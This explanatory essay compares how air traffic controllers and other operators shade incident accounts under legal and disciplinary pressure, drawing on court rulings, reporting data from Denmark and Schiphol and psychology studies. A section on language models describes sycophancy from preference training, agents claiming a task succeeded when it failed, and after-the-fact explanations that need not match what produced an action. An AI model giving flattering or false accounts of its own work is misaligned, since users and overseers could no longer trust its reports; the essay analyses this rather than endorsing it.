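# Blame, legal risk and self-protection in accounts of incidents, by people and by language models

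## What an incident account is and who asks for it

An incident account is an explanation of what happened in an accident or near miss, and why, given by a person or system involved. It can be a written report, an interview with an investigator or an answer to a question at the scene. In aviation, rail, shipping and medicine, the most useful account often comes from the operator, the person who was at the controls or providing the service, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a nurse. Employers, claimants and prosecutors are also most likely to blame the operator, so an account given for the sake of safety can do the operator serious harm.

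Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also give accounts of this kind when someone asks why they botched a task. A model can't lose a licence or be sentenced by a court, but its explanations, like people's, can be inaccurate.

### One event, several inquiries

Suppose a controller in an airport tower sends an inspection vehicle onto the runway to look for debris. Four minutes later she clears an airliner to take off from the same runway. The pilot begins to roll, sees the vehicle's lights ahead and brakes hard. The aircraft stops in time, but the braking throws a flight attendant against a bulkhead and breaks his arm.

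At least four kinds of inquiry can follow. A safety investigation is meant to prevent the same thing from happening again, not to assign blame or liability. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work in the United States, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) does it in Britain. The employer runs a disciplinary inquiry to decide whether the controller followed procedure and should keep her post, and a regulator may consider similar questions about her licence. In a civil claim, the attendant's lawyers try to show whose carelessness broke his arm and who must pay for it. Police and prosecutors consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether they could prove it.

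All of these people want to know whether she had forgotten the vehicle. If she says she had, a safety investigator asks about workload and memory aids. A claimant's lawyer treats her answer as evidence of a breach of duty, and a prosecutor may treat it as an admission.

If someone had died, an English coroner would also have opened an inquest. *Chapter 21* (2026) of the guidance for coroners from the Judiciary of England and Wales notes that coroners and safety investigators both look for causes without attributing blame, but their objectives only partly overlap. For instance, a coroner may have to examine the medical care a victim received between the crash and death, which the safety investigators may never have looked at. The guidance advises coroners that it is usually best to wait for the safety report and then rely on its findings about the cause.

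Britain's prosecutors and its air, marine and rail accident investigators agreed in their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2008, signed in its present form in 2020) that criminal and safety investigations run in parallel and draw on the available evidence for "separate and different purposes", so criminal investigators need not wait for the safety investigation to finish. Parallel investigations seem to have become more common. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a collection of aviation accidents that led to criminal investigations, with 27 between 1956 and 1999 and 28 between 2000 and 2009. The collection includes only the cases its compilers found, and recent ones are easier to find. Air traffic also grew over the period, so the figures do not show how likely an accident was to lead to a criminal investigation.

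The inquiries can also overlap. After two airliners came close to colliding at Boston's Logan airport in June 2026, both the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened investigations, as KTVU reported in *FAA probes near-miss between Delta, American Airlines flights in Boston* (2026). The FAA regulates American aviation and employs most of the country's controllers. It can also take part in the NTSB's investigations. After a runway incident at New York's Kennedy airport in 2024, the NTSB listed the FAA, the controllers' union, several airlines and the pilots' unions as parties to its investigation. Parties lend specialists to help with the fact-finding. A controller who talks to the safety investigators may therefore be giving her account to an inquiry in which her employer is taking part.

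### How a statement travels

The best-documented British example began in August 2015, when a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, on the south coast of England. Eleven people died and the pilot survived. Police took about 330 statements. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which has the power to compel answers, ran its own investigation and interviewed the pilot. The police then asked the High Court for his statements to the AAIB, film from cockpit cameras and the results of technical tests.

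In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor*, Singh (2016) ruled that the police could have the film and nothing else, so what the pilot had told the AAIB was withheld from them. He explained that an AAIB interview aims to get the fullest possible information, while a police interview seeks evidence that a criminal court might use. He also pointed out that the police could still question the pilot themselves under the usual caution, and he understood that they had already done so. A policy in European Union Agency for Railways (2022) similarly protects statements to safety investigators without stopping police or judicial authorities from taking their own. Under caution, the pilot was free to stay silent, and whatever he did say could become evidence. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

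In the inquest that followed, a court held that the coroner could not use protected safety material, even though it had already been made public at the criminal trial (UK Inquest Law Blog, *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*). Safety privilege, the legal rule that keeps such material out of other proceedings, therefore applied differently in the trial and the inquest.

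Safety investigators also publish material from their inquiries. The explanation that the Boston controller gave the NTSB for his mistake was in the news 33 days after the event. Accounts given inside a company have even less protection. According to legal research cited in a National Academies study of incident reporting at American airports, an organisation can protect the people who report to it only as far as the law permits. An airport manager who promises confidentiality cannot guarantee that a court will uphold it.

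Singh quotes a note in the 2010 edition of the international civil aviation rules on accident investigation. It warns that statements witnesses give voluntarily could be used in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings, and that witnesses might then stop speaking openly to investigators. This concern has some basis in experience. According to a hearing record of the US House of Representatives, witnesses apparently impeded an NTSB inquiry into a pipeline rupture at Bellingham, Washington, by refusing to cooperate for fear of incriminating themselves.

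### What only the operator can supply

An investigator might be tempted to do without the witness. The runway in the invented example has plenty of instruments around it. The radio recording holds the controller's words and the second at which she spoke them. Ground radar holds the positions of the airliner and the vehicle, and the tower's log shows that she never switched on the reminder that marks a runway as occupied. From these an investigator can establish what she did. Only the controller can supply the following:

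- whether she looked at the runway before she spoke, and what she saw there
- whether she had forgotten the vehicle or believed that it had left, perhaps because she took another driver's "runway vacated" for his
- what she expected the airliner and the vehicle to do next
- what she intended to say, if the clearance was a slip of the tongue
- what held her attention in the half-minute before
- how she usually reminds herself that a runway is occupied, and why she did not do it this time.

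The answers matter because different errors need different fixes. A better reminder would help a controller who forgot, but it would do little for one who misheard a call sign.

The Boston case is similar to the invented one, and *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026) describes what the NTSB learned from each source. A controller cleared a Delta flight to land on one runway, behind a small plane, and then cleared an American flight to take off on a crossing runway. The American crew began to roll, stopped after eight seconds because of a false cockpit warning, and started again 23 seconds later. The jets, with 318 people on board, came within 670 feet of each other. Investigators could have learned nearly all of this from recordings.

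They could not have provided what the controller told the investigators. He said he had seen the American jet start to roll and had then turned to the small plane to make sure it got out of Delta's way. When the collision alarm sounded he felt confused, because the small plane was moving out of the way. He added that he normally tilts a flight's paper strip once he has cleared it for take-off, and that the American strip was not tilted. Part of his account fits a recording in which he asks the American crew where they are going and they reply that he cleared them. Only his own account supports his claim that he was confused. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. It will not have the pilots' conversation, because the cockpit voice recorders keep two hours of sound and had overwritten the close call before the NTSB asked for them.

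Even a perfect recording of a warning does not show how the listener understood it. On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire truck on the runway, and both pilots died, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The controller had called "stop", but one of the two firefighters in the truck told investigators that he heard the word and did not know who it was for, according to PBS's *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision*. He understood only when the controller named the truck, which by then was on the runway. Two days after the crash, investigators still had conflicting information even about which of the two controllers on duty had been handling ground vehicles, according to KIOS's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026).

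An operator's account can be both useful and self-serving. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reprints a report from a pilot who landed with the wheels up. He wrote that he had not noticed that the landing gear light was out, and that his new noise-cancelling headset had kept him from hearing the warning horn. That explanation shifts some of the cause from him to his equipment. But he also wrote that three people had tried the headsets on the ground and all found the horn completely masked, a problem that a recording of the horn would not have revealed.

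Other claims are harder to test. The same chapter describes an analysis of confidential reports and follow-up interviews with Scottish railway staff. Organisational and managerial causes made up 54% of the factors behind unsafe acts, such as breaking a rule, compared with 30% of those behind near misses. Poor management may be behind most rule-breaking, or people may tend to blame management when they explain why they broke a rule. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

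Honest operators also get things wrong. People partly reconstruct what they remember, and what the controller learns about the vehicle afterwards can change what she thinks she saw. But she was there, and she retains some memory of what she noticed.

### How a language model comes to explain itself

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. Developers first set those values by training the model to predict the next piece of text throughout a very large body of writing. To produce an answer, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

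A model fresh from this stage continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Preference training is one of the main ways in which developers turn it into a better one. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person, or another model that imitates a person's judgment, marks the better one. In the classic version, developers use many such marks to train a separate scoring model. If it gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

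1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

This procedure does not compare answers with the facts. Accuracy counts only as far as raters can recognise it and care about it, so a confident or agreeable answer may beat a correct one. A model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. For some tasks, developers also reward answers that pass automatic checks, such as a program's tests, but these checks may miss errors too.

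Many language models now take actions as well as write text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to delete a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next step. The saved log of these steps is an agent's closest equivalent to a flight recorder.

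Suppose an agent told to clear out old files deletes a folder that was still in use, and the user types "why did you do that?" The software adds the question to the end of the session's text, and the model generates an answer token by token, the same way it generated its earlier output. It can describe what it did quite well because the commands are in the text. But the text doesn't contain a reason unless the model wrote one down at the time, and the model has no separate record of its motives. A different model given the same log would very likely produce an equally fluent explanation, even though it had deleted nothing.

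Some of these answers may still be useful. A model answering in the same session can draw on its internal calculations for earlier text as well as on the text itself, so its answer could in principle reflect part of what produced the deletion. Many models also write out reasoning before they act, which gives an investigator a record from before the question was asked, though that reasoning may not match the calculation that led to the action. If a model had been directing traffic in the tower, its log would take the place of the radio recording and the radar. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model could supply anything on the controller's list, which covers what she noticed, expected and intended.

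For both kinds of witness, the question is which pressures distort an account, and in which direction. For the controller, the pressure comes largely from possible punishment and liability, and it mostly leads her to say less. She may keep silent, leave something out, stay vague or place the cause elsewhere. Any of these is a self-protective distortion if it lowers her exposure to blame, whether or not she means it to. Safety privilege is meant to reduce this pressure, as is just culture, a policy under which honest errors go unpunished but gross negligence and wilful violations do not.

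A model has no such exposure, so any bias in its account comes from its training and from how people phrase their questions. The direction of that bias is harder to predict than in a person's account. A model may claim that a task succeeded when the evidence shows that it failed (a false success), or accept blame for an error it did not make (over-admission). People over-admit too, out of guilt or under pressure. But an investigator who hears a controller play down her part knows which way to correct her account, while a user reading a model's explanation often doesn't know which way to correct it.

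## How fear of punishment changes an account

A controller who fears for her licence has easier ways to protect herself than inventing a story, and some of them involve no false statement.

### Silence, omission, vagueness, blame and memory

The controller could choose not to file a report. In the incident as described, the safety office would still find out, because a flight attendant broke his arm and the crew will certainly report it. But if the pilot had seen the vehicle's lights before he began to roll, he might have waited for it to leave, departed a minute late, and assumed that the tower would report the mistake. If the controller then said nothing, the safety office might never learn that there was anything to investigate.

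She could also file a report that leaves something out. She writes that she cleared the airliner while the vehicle was on the runway, which the radio recording shows anyway, and does not mention that she was talking to a colleague about the next day's shifts. Every sentence in the report is true, but an investigator may conclude that she had too much traffic to handle and recommend more staff.

Vague wording has a similar effect. "The runway was believed to be clear at the time of the clearance" is accurate but omits who believed this and why. A lawyer might well recommend such a sentence because a claimant would find it hard to use against the controller, but a safety investigator would find it just as hard to use for redesigning the reminder.

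Or she could blame something else, writing that the driver's radio call was garbled or that the reminder switch is badly placed. Such an explanation is awkward for an investigator because it may be right. The pilot who blamed his headset for a wheels-up landing, for example, seems to have found a real problem with the headset.

Finally, she may sincerely remember the event in a way that favours her. She is sure she remembers looking down the runway before she spoke, because she always looks. She believes what she is saying, so no one can catch her in a lie.

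To lie, a speaker must believe her statement is false and want others to accept it. A motivated belief is one she holds sincerely, but would hold less firmly, or not at all, if it made her look worse. The two can sound identical in an interview, but they probably need different remedies. If the controller is lying to keep her licence, a credible promise that her statement will not reach the regulator might change what she says. But if her memory has already changed, the promise can't restore it. Interviewing her early, before she has gone over the event many times or heard other people's versions, might help more, and so might a recording to check her account against.

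### When a report is worth the risk

For the deliberate part of the problem, a simple inequality is useful. A person reports when

qS + c − v < pT

Here *q* is the chance that someone uses the report against her, and *S* is the sanction she then faces. The effort of reporting is *c*, and *v* is the value she sees in it, for instance because she expects the airport to fix something. The chance that the event comes to light if she doesn't report it is *p*, and *T* is the sanction for having kept quiet. Any units will do as long as every term shares them.

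In the version of the incident where no one was hurt, suppose *S* = 100, *c* = 2, *v* = 5, *p* = 0.1 and *T* = 150. *T* is larger than *S* because she would be punished for concealing the error as well as for making it. If she thinks there is an even chance that someone will use the report against her (*q* = 0.5), the left side is 50 + 2 − 5 = 47 and the right side is 15, so she stays silent. If *q* falls to 0.05, the left side is 2, so she reports.

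The switch comes at *q* = 0.18, so a promise of confidentiality doesn't have to be perfect to get a report out of her, but she has to believe it. Her decision depends on her own estimate of *q*, which one well-publicised prosecution could raise even if the true risk stayed the same.

An employer could also change the other side of the inequality. With *q* still at 0.5, she would report if the chance of discovery rose above about 31%. Harsher punishment for concealment has much less effect when discovery is unlikely. With *p* at 0.1, *T* would have to exceed 470, nearly five times the sanction for the error itself, before she would report.

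The same calculation applies to each fact within a report. Once she is writing the report, adding a sentence takes almost no effort, so *c* is about zero. The radio recording will reveal the clearance anyway, so *p* is close to 1 for that fact. At *q* = 0.5 the sides are 45 and about 150, so she includes it. No microphone picked up the conversation about shifts, so *p* is close to 0 for that fact. The sides are 45 and 0, so she leaves it out. Even at *q* = 0.05 the sides are only equal, so she might or might not include it. Protection strong enough to get her to report may therefore be too weak to get her to include the one fact an investigator could not get elsewhere.

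Facts differ in how damaging they are and how useful they seem. Nobody calculates these differences exactly, but operators do seem to reason along these lines. According to *Is Criminalization Bad For Safety?*, a chapter of the book *Just Culture*, many practitioners admit that they file a report only when someone else might disclose the incident. The chapter's example is a controller who expects the pilot to report a close call. Such reports will mostly repeat what other sources contain.

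### Leniency and deterrence

An employer or a legislature that wants more reports could reduce the sanction for people who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not make people take less care.

In the basic model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, and some gain more from it than others. An authority checks people at random and fines those it catches. With a 10% chance of a check and a fine of 150, the expected fine is 15, so everyone who would gain more than 15 commits the act. The authority then lets anyone who reports the act pay a smaller, fixed fine and avoid the check. People accept this offer if the smaller fine is no more than 15.

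Suppose the authority sets the fine for people who report at exactly 15. Someone tempted by the act expects to lose 15 whether or not they would report it, so deterrence is unchanged. The authority saves money because it no longer has to check the people who have reported. Those who dislike risk are also better off, since they pay 15 for certain instead of risking a fine of 150. This is the reporting inequality with *q* = 1 and *c* = *v* = 0, except that Kaplow and Shavell assume people report when the two sides are equal.

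Forgetting a vehicle is not a choice, but neglecting to switch on the reminder is sometimes closer to one, so penalties may still deter it. Kaplow and Shavell note that their result also holds when an act causes harm only some of the time and people report the harm. If one skipped reminder in a thousand leads to an incident, the expected penalty for skipping it once is 0.015, whether the controller would report the incident or hide it.

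The discount needed depends on the chance of discovery. If that chance is 90%, people will come forward for a reduced sanction of 135, but if it is 10%, they won't accept more than 15. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to confessions, arguing that a suspect should get a large reduction for confessing while the police have little evidence and a small one once they have a strong case.

The argument supports protecting information that only the operator can supply. If nobody else could ever discover an error, the operator would not expect to be punished for it, so waiving the penalty would not weaken deterrence. The argument does not support an amnesty for everything in a report. If a controller could escape a penalty just by being the first to report an error that radar would have revealed anyway, the controller would lose a reason to be careful.

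A longer version of the model also covers partial honesty, since people can commit acts of different seriousness and may admit to a less serious one than they committed. The best scheme is to check people most often when they admit nothing, and never when they admit to the worst acts, because overstating one's guilt only increases the punishment. Outside the model, people sometimes confess to things they did not do.

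In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a report is a plain admission that the authority can check, whereas an incident account is an explanation, and much of it can't be checked. They also value reports mainly for saving enforcement costs, though they add in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, which is closer to what a safety investigator wants. If reports prevent later accidents, it may be worth setting the reduced sanction below 15 and accepting somewhat weaker deterrence.

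Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people still fail to report. The reduction in punishment for reporting may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not realise what they have done, and some know that their own chance of being caught is unusually low. They thought the reductions offered in practice were often modest, even where people who kept quiet had a good chance of escaping punishment.

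### What victims, witnesses and supervisors blame

The inequality covers what people choose to hide. Psychologists have also asked whether people's sincere explanations of accidents protect the people who give them. Elaine Walster proposed in 1966 that observers hold someone more responsible as the consequences of an accident get worse, because the thought that a serious accident could happen to anyone is frightening. Her participants held the owner of a car that rolled down a hill more responsible when it injured people than when it did little harm.

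Schmidtgoessling (1978) recounts in *Effects of Foreseeability, Ambiguity of Causality, and Severity of Outcome* that other researchers had trouble repeating this result. One of them, Kelly Shaver, suggested that observers assign less responsibility when they could find themselves in the same situation or see themselves as similar to the person involved, since they might one day need the same leniency. Psychologists call both his idea and the earlier one defensive attribution. On Shaver's version, a fellow controller would judge the woman in the tower more gently than a passenger would.

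Experimental results are mixed. Schmidtgoessling played recordings of an accident to 200 students and found that severity alone did not affect how much responsibility they assigned, though she thought her test was weak. Moroi, in *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, asked 153 undergraduates to judge four traffic accidents. Severity affected their judgments of the people who caused the accidents but not of the victims, and the main analysis did not support Shaver's hypothesis. However, Jerry Burger pooled 22 studies in 1981 and found that people do assign less responsibility to those who resemble them.

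Interviews after real accidents show a clearer pattern. For *Defensive attribution hypothesis and serious occupational accidents* (1992), researchers interviewed 73 victims, 65 co-workers and 71 foremen about 99 serious accidents in southern Finland. The victims tended to name external causes, while the co-workers and foremen tended to name the victim's own actions. Gyekye, in *Causal Attributions for Industrial Accidents*, compared Finnish answers with those of 121 victims, 117 co-workers and 82 supervisors in Ghana. The Finnish groups are exactly the same size as in the 1992 study, so the two papers probably share those interviews and should not count as independent evidence. These are the percentages who answered yes to two of Gyekye's questions:

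| Who answered | Victim followed safety policy (Ghana) | Victim followed safety policy (Finland) | Another way of doing the job was possible (Ghana) | Another way of doing the job was possible (Finland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 97% | 88% | 41% | 60% |
| Co-workers | 83% | 75% | 36% | 69% |
| Supervisors | 42% | 72% | 51% | 69% |

In Ghana, victims and supervisors were 55 percentage points apart on whether the victim had followed the safety policy, compared with 16 points in Finland. Gyekye attributes the difference between the countries mainly to culture, saying Ghanaians are more inclined to explain events by circumstances. But the Ghanaian sample included miners, while the Finnish one came only from factories, so the type of work may also have contributed.

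It is harder to tell who was right. Gyekye argues that victims should have named their own actions more often, because earlier research blames human error for 80–85% of accidents. That average does not show what caused these particular accidents, and it also depends on people's judgments about causes. Supervisors are responsible for safety on the site, so they too have a reason to blame an accident on a worker who broke a rule.

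Gyekye promised participants that their answers would stay confidential and that their employers would not see them, yet victims and supervisors disagreed widely. The victims may not have trusted the promise, or they may have believed what they said. The study had no comparison group that received no promise, so we can't know whether the promise made anyone more candid.

A self-favouring explanation need not come from wishful thinking alone. In *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008) reviewed why people take credit for good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones, and concluded that motives and ordinary reasoning often work together. A controller who has given safe clearances for twenty years would prefer to think that something unusual must have happened this time, but her record also gives her some grounds for thinking so.

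### Remembering oneself as more generous

To separate the wish from the reasoning, researchers need to know exactly what a person did. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments, with 3,190 people in total, that made this possible. Participants decided five times how to split a sum of money, each time with a different anonymous partner. They then took a short numeracy test, after which the researchers unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given away on average. Participants earned a bonus for remembering accurately.

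In four of the experiments, the researchers also asked participants what they considered a fair split. People who gave less than their own standard tended to remember giving more than they had. In the three of these experiments where people chose freely, this bias was small to moderate, between 0.30 and 0.54 standard deviations. People who met their own standard showed no reliable bias, even if that standard was low and they gave little.

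People who gave more than they thought was fair showed no tendency to remember giving less than they had. We would expect that tendency if people were innocently forgetting what they gave and filling the gap with what they think is fair.

The last two experiments tested the role of responsibility. One group chose freely, and a second group had to make the same transfers as people in the first. Members of the second group whose transfers fell below their own standard still showed a bias of 0.28, compared with 0.40 among those who had chosen freely. Among these people, the bias was 0.50 for those who felt responsible anyway and effectively zero (0.05) for those who felt no responsibility at all. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the people who felt responsible may also have differed from the others in some other way.

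Carlson and colleagues think participants were more likely misremembering than lying, because the choices were anonymous and anyone who knowingly gave a figure above the true one lost money without impressing anyone. They can't rule out that some people paid a little to look better. The bias was also far from universal, since in the third experiment 79 of the 143 people who fell short of their own standard made no memory error.

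### From the laboratory to the interview room

An accident interview differs from these experiments in most ways that could matter. The participants were selfish on purpose, in private and over small sums, and no one could punish them for it. They had to recall one number a few minutes later. The controller made a mistake that others saw and that injured someone. She has to recall what she noticed and expected, perhaps days later and after hearing the recording.

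These differences could make the bias larger or smaller in an interview than in the experiments, so the experiments are a poor guide to its size there. A longer delay and repeated retelling give memory more chances to change. But Carlson and colleagues suggest that people may remember serious or witnessed wrongdoing well and protect themselves in other ways, such as thinking worse of their peers. The workplace interviews have the opposite weakness, because they covered real accidents but the researchers had no independent record of what each victim had done.

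The experiments make it plausible that a person with every reason to be accurate, and no punishment to fear, can still misremember events in her own favour within minutes. If felt responsibility also drives this in operators, the controllers who blame themselves most may be the ones whose memories change most. Immunity would do little to prevent this, because it limits what other people can do with a controller's account but doesn't change her opinion of herself.

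### Shame and loyalty

Shame can also keep people quiet about things they remember clearly. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who worked with infectious agents and five who worked in aviation. Twelve of the 15 laboratory workers said that their organisation had a reporting system but that people used it only for serious incidents. Their reasons included blame and fear of losing their jobs, but also fear of seeming clumsy and a feeling that mistakes were personal failures. They also cited complicated paperwork, which raises *c* in the inequality, and a belief that reports only lead to more rules, which lowers *v*.

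One interviewee described a case in which vials of HIV samples burst and drops went into the eyes of a worker who was not wearing safety goggles. The worker hesitated even to tell the supervisor, for fear of being scolded, and the interviewee had to argue hard for a report. Vijayan found the participants through personal contacts and paraphrased their answers, so the interviews are better evidence that these motives exist than of how common they are.

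The inequality can include shame as a loss of 25 that the controller suffers whenever others learn of her mistake. This is certain if she reports and has a 10% chance of happening if she keeps quiet. If the law protects her statement completely, *q* is zero, so the left side is 2 − 5 + 25 = 22 and the right side is 0.1 × (150 + 25) = 17.5. The left side is larger, so she stays silent even though nobody can use the report against her.

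Loyalty is a separate problem, because immunity for the speaker doesn't protect the people she names. One laboratory worker told Vijayan that even if management promised not to blame anyone, the person in the report would feel bad, and nobody could be sure that no action would follow. Reporting a senior colleague seemed riskier still. Suppose the controller lost track of the vehicle because a supervisor, who is also a friend, had asked her to cover a second position. If she leaves him out, her part looks larger than it was. An investigator who expects operators to play down their role would then overestimate her part even further.

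These motives can weaken, but slowly. A laboratory supervisor who encouraged reports told Vijayan that the team took two to three years to stop seeing them as negative. Team members now file reports without being asked, but they still decide privately which incidents are serious enough to mention.

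## Whether punishment and disclosure reduce reporting

If fear stops operators from reporting incidents, the number of reports should fall when reporting becomes riskier and rise when it becomes safer. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. But safety specialists often cite two cases, in Denmark and the Netherlands, where the risk of reporting changed sharply while someone was counting the reports.

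### Denmark

Before 2001, a Danish pilot who sent an occurrence report to the Civil Aviation Administration had no protection if a journalist asked to see it or if it revealed a breach of aviation law. Denmark's 2003 paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, describes this system and its replacement.

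The old system failed because freedom-of-information law forced the administration to disclose the contents of reports in 1997. Airlines criticized the administration, and the accident investigation board stopped giving it additional information. In 1998 the administration received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Henning Christensen, its director of quality and analysis, in *Learning from Incidents* (2007).

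This fall in reporting is better evidence about disclosure than about punishment. Prosecutors could already use reports before 1997, but Christensen's outline of those years mentions no prosecution of anyone who had filed one. The new risk was that outsiders could read the reports. The two risks overlap, since a published report can reach an employer or a prosecutor. Guidance from Eurocontrol (2022), which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, describes the courts as the main concern but adds that parts of the media had dealt aggressively with apparent safety breaches. It is also unclear who stopped reporting. An airline may fear bad publicity more than its pilots do, and Christensen doesn't separate reports that companies held back from those that individuals never wrote.

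The administration began talks with the transport ministry in 1998. Two years later the chairman of the controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group that wrote a guide to just culture. In 2001 parliament voted unanimously to change the law.

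From August 2001, it was illegal for pilots, controllers and others with aviation licences not to report an occurrence, and for officials to disclose a report. Prosecutors could no longer use a report to prosecute the person who had filed it. According to the GAIN Working Group E guide, people had to report within 72 hours, and the immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by substance abuse.

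The number of reports rose quickly. Flight reports increased by more than 75%, and in 2002 the administration received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 69% of them from flight operations and 24% from air traffic control. Reporting then stayed near that level. The total reached 20,722 by late March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year according to Christensen, so the increase was probably not just a short-lived response to a publicity campaign.

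The best-known Danish figures are more dramatic, with controllers at Naviair, the country's air traffic service, filing 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. But reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. All 15 of the earlier reports therefore seem to have concerned losses of separation, while well over 900 of the later ones concerned other events. Because the sixty-fold increase mostly reflects kinds of event that controllers had not been reporting at all, the threefold increase in reported losses of separation is a fairer comparison. If the true number of these losses stayed about the same, controllers had not reported about two in three of them before the change.

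This can't be credited to immunity alone, because so much else changed at the same time. The law protected reports, but it also made failing to report punishable. Naviair wrote to every controller and held briefings, where controllers raised their doubts about confidentiality and punishment. It set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers file electronically, and told them what had come of their reports. Together, the Danish changes moved every quantity in the reporting inequality in the direction that favours reporting. There was no comparison group that received, say, the legal duty without the immunity.

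Denmark's paper for ICAO does not give the baseline year for its 75% rise. If flight reports had also halved by 1998 and were still at that level when the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of the 1996 figure. Much of the new law's apparent success would then have been a recovery from the disclosures of 1997.

### The Schiphol prosecution

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility, a controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 for take-off while a tug was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta crew saw the 747 and stopped in time. Controllers had misread the 747's position and direction on the ground radar display, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rejected Takeoff Prevents Runway Collision After System of ATC Defenses Fails* (2001).

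The Delta captain reported the incident to the aviation police, and in 2000 prosecutors took three members of the tower staff to court: a trainee controller, the instructor and their assistant. In November 2002 a court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. It also noted that working conditions in the tower had been less than ideal. Their employer, the Dutch air traffic service LVNL, was angry and thought that prosecutors should have charged the organisation instead, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024). (The service's own report counts two defendants, but the other accounts agree on three.)

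Several publications state that controllers then filed half as many reports, but they differ on when the drop happened and which reports it covered. The journalist Julian Moxon attributes a 50% fall to the prosecution and quotes LVNL's head, Eric Kroese: "We are still suffering because of it." Flight International dates the halving from the start of the prosecution in 2000. *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes a 50% fall over the years of legal proceedings. Another SKYbrary article places the drop after the convictions of 2002. A third limits it to serious incidents in which LVNL had a part, and adds that reporting recovered after about five years.

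The closest thing to raw data is a chart in Houtman's (2009) master's thesis, *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, which plots LVNL's incident reports by year and severity from 1999 to 2008. Reports of both severe and less severe incidents dipped, which does not fit the claim that only reports of serious incidents fell. Houtman attributes the dip to the sentencing of the controllers, but he also writes that the dip is visible in 2001, before the final verdict in November 2002.

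The fall in reports came before the verdict, so the verdict cannot have caused it. The prosecution could have, which would fit another of Houtman's hypotheses, that the start of a criminal investigation is enough to discourage reports. The court punished nobody, but seeing three colleagues go through years of legal proceedings may still deter a controller from reporting. However, the chart begins in 1999, after the incident, so there are only two earlier years to compare with 2001. Houtman also gives no figure for the fall when discussing the chart.

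The 50% figure may also be a single estimate that many people have repeated. Moxon got it from a meeting where Eurocontrol used the case as an example, and Flight International got it from LVNL. Houtman relies on a 2003 paper by Job Brüggen, who was LVNL's safety manager when he looked back on the case in 2024. Houtman had left the aviation police to work for LVNL. The figure could still be right, because LVNL received the reports, but LVNL also had a grievance against the prosecutors.

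Houtman asked two Dutch airlines whether they had seen the same effect after accidents that led to criminal investigations, one of which ended in the prosecution of the airline's pilots. Neither had seen reports fall after the accident, the start of the case or the sentencing. One had a dip in 2003 that it could not connect to the investigation, followed by a rise that it credited to a campaign for more reports. It acknowledged that the prosecution might have had an effect too small to see in its figures. Houtman suggests, without having tested it, that alarm may spread faster among controllers because they talk to many colleagues during a shift, while pilots spend theirs with one other person.

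Erik Merckx, who headed a safety division at Eurocontrol, told Flight International that no comparable fall in reporting had appeared across Europe, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new. The Dutch case is one of very few in which anyone has quantified the effect of a prosecution, and people are more likely to write about a tower where reports halved than about an airline where reporting did not change.

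People also have to know about a legal risk before they can fear it. Houtman described an imaginary mid-air collision to a 28-year-old pilot who was training to be an instructor. She said she would tell the police that she had not seen the other aircraft, and was appalled when he told her that this could lead to her arrest for involuntary manslaughter. He concluded from his interviews that operators often incriminate themselves without asking for a lawyer, and that they stop talking openly once they learn the possible consequences. A prosecution may therefore make people less open because thousands of them learn from it about a risk they had always run.

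### What operators report about themselves

Surveys cover many more workplaces than these two national cases, but they rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* (2021) surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe and compared them with pilots from an earlier Australian study.

| | Europe | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
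| Had failed to report, or had under-reported, safety information | 33% | 53% |

European law recognises just culture, which the researchers point to as a clear difference between the two groups. They say they don't know whether it affected trust or reporting. The airlines, unions and national habits also differ.

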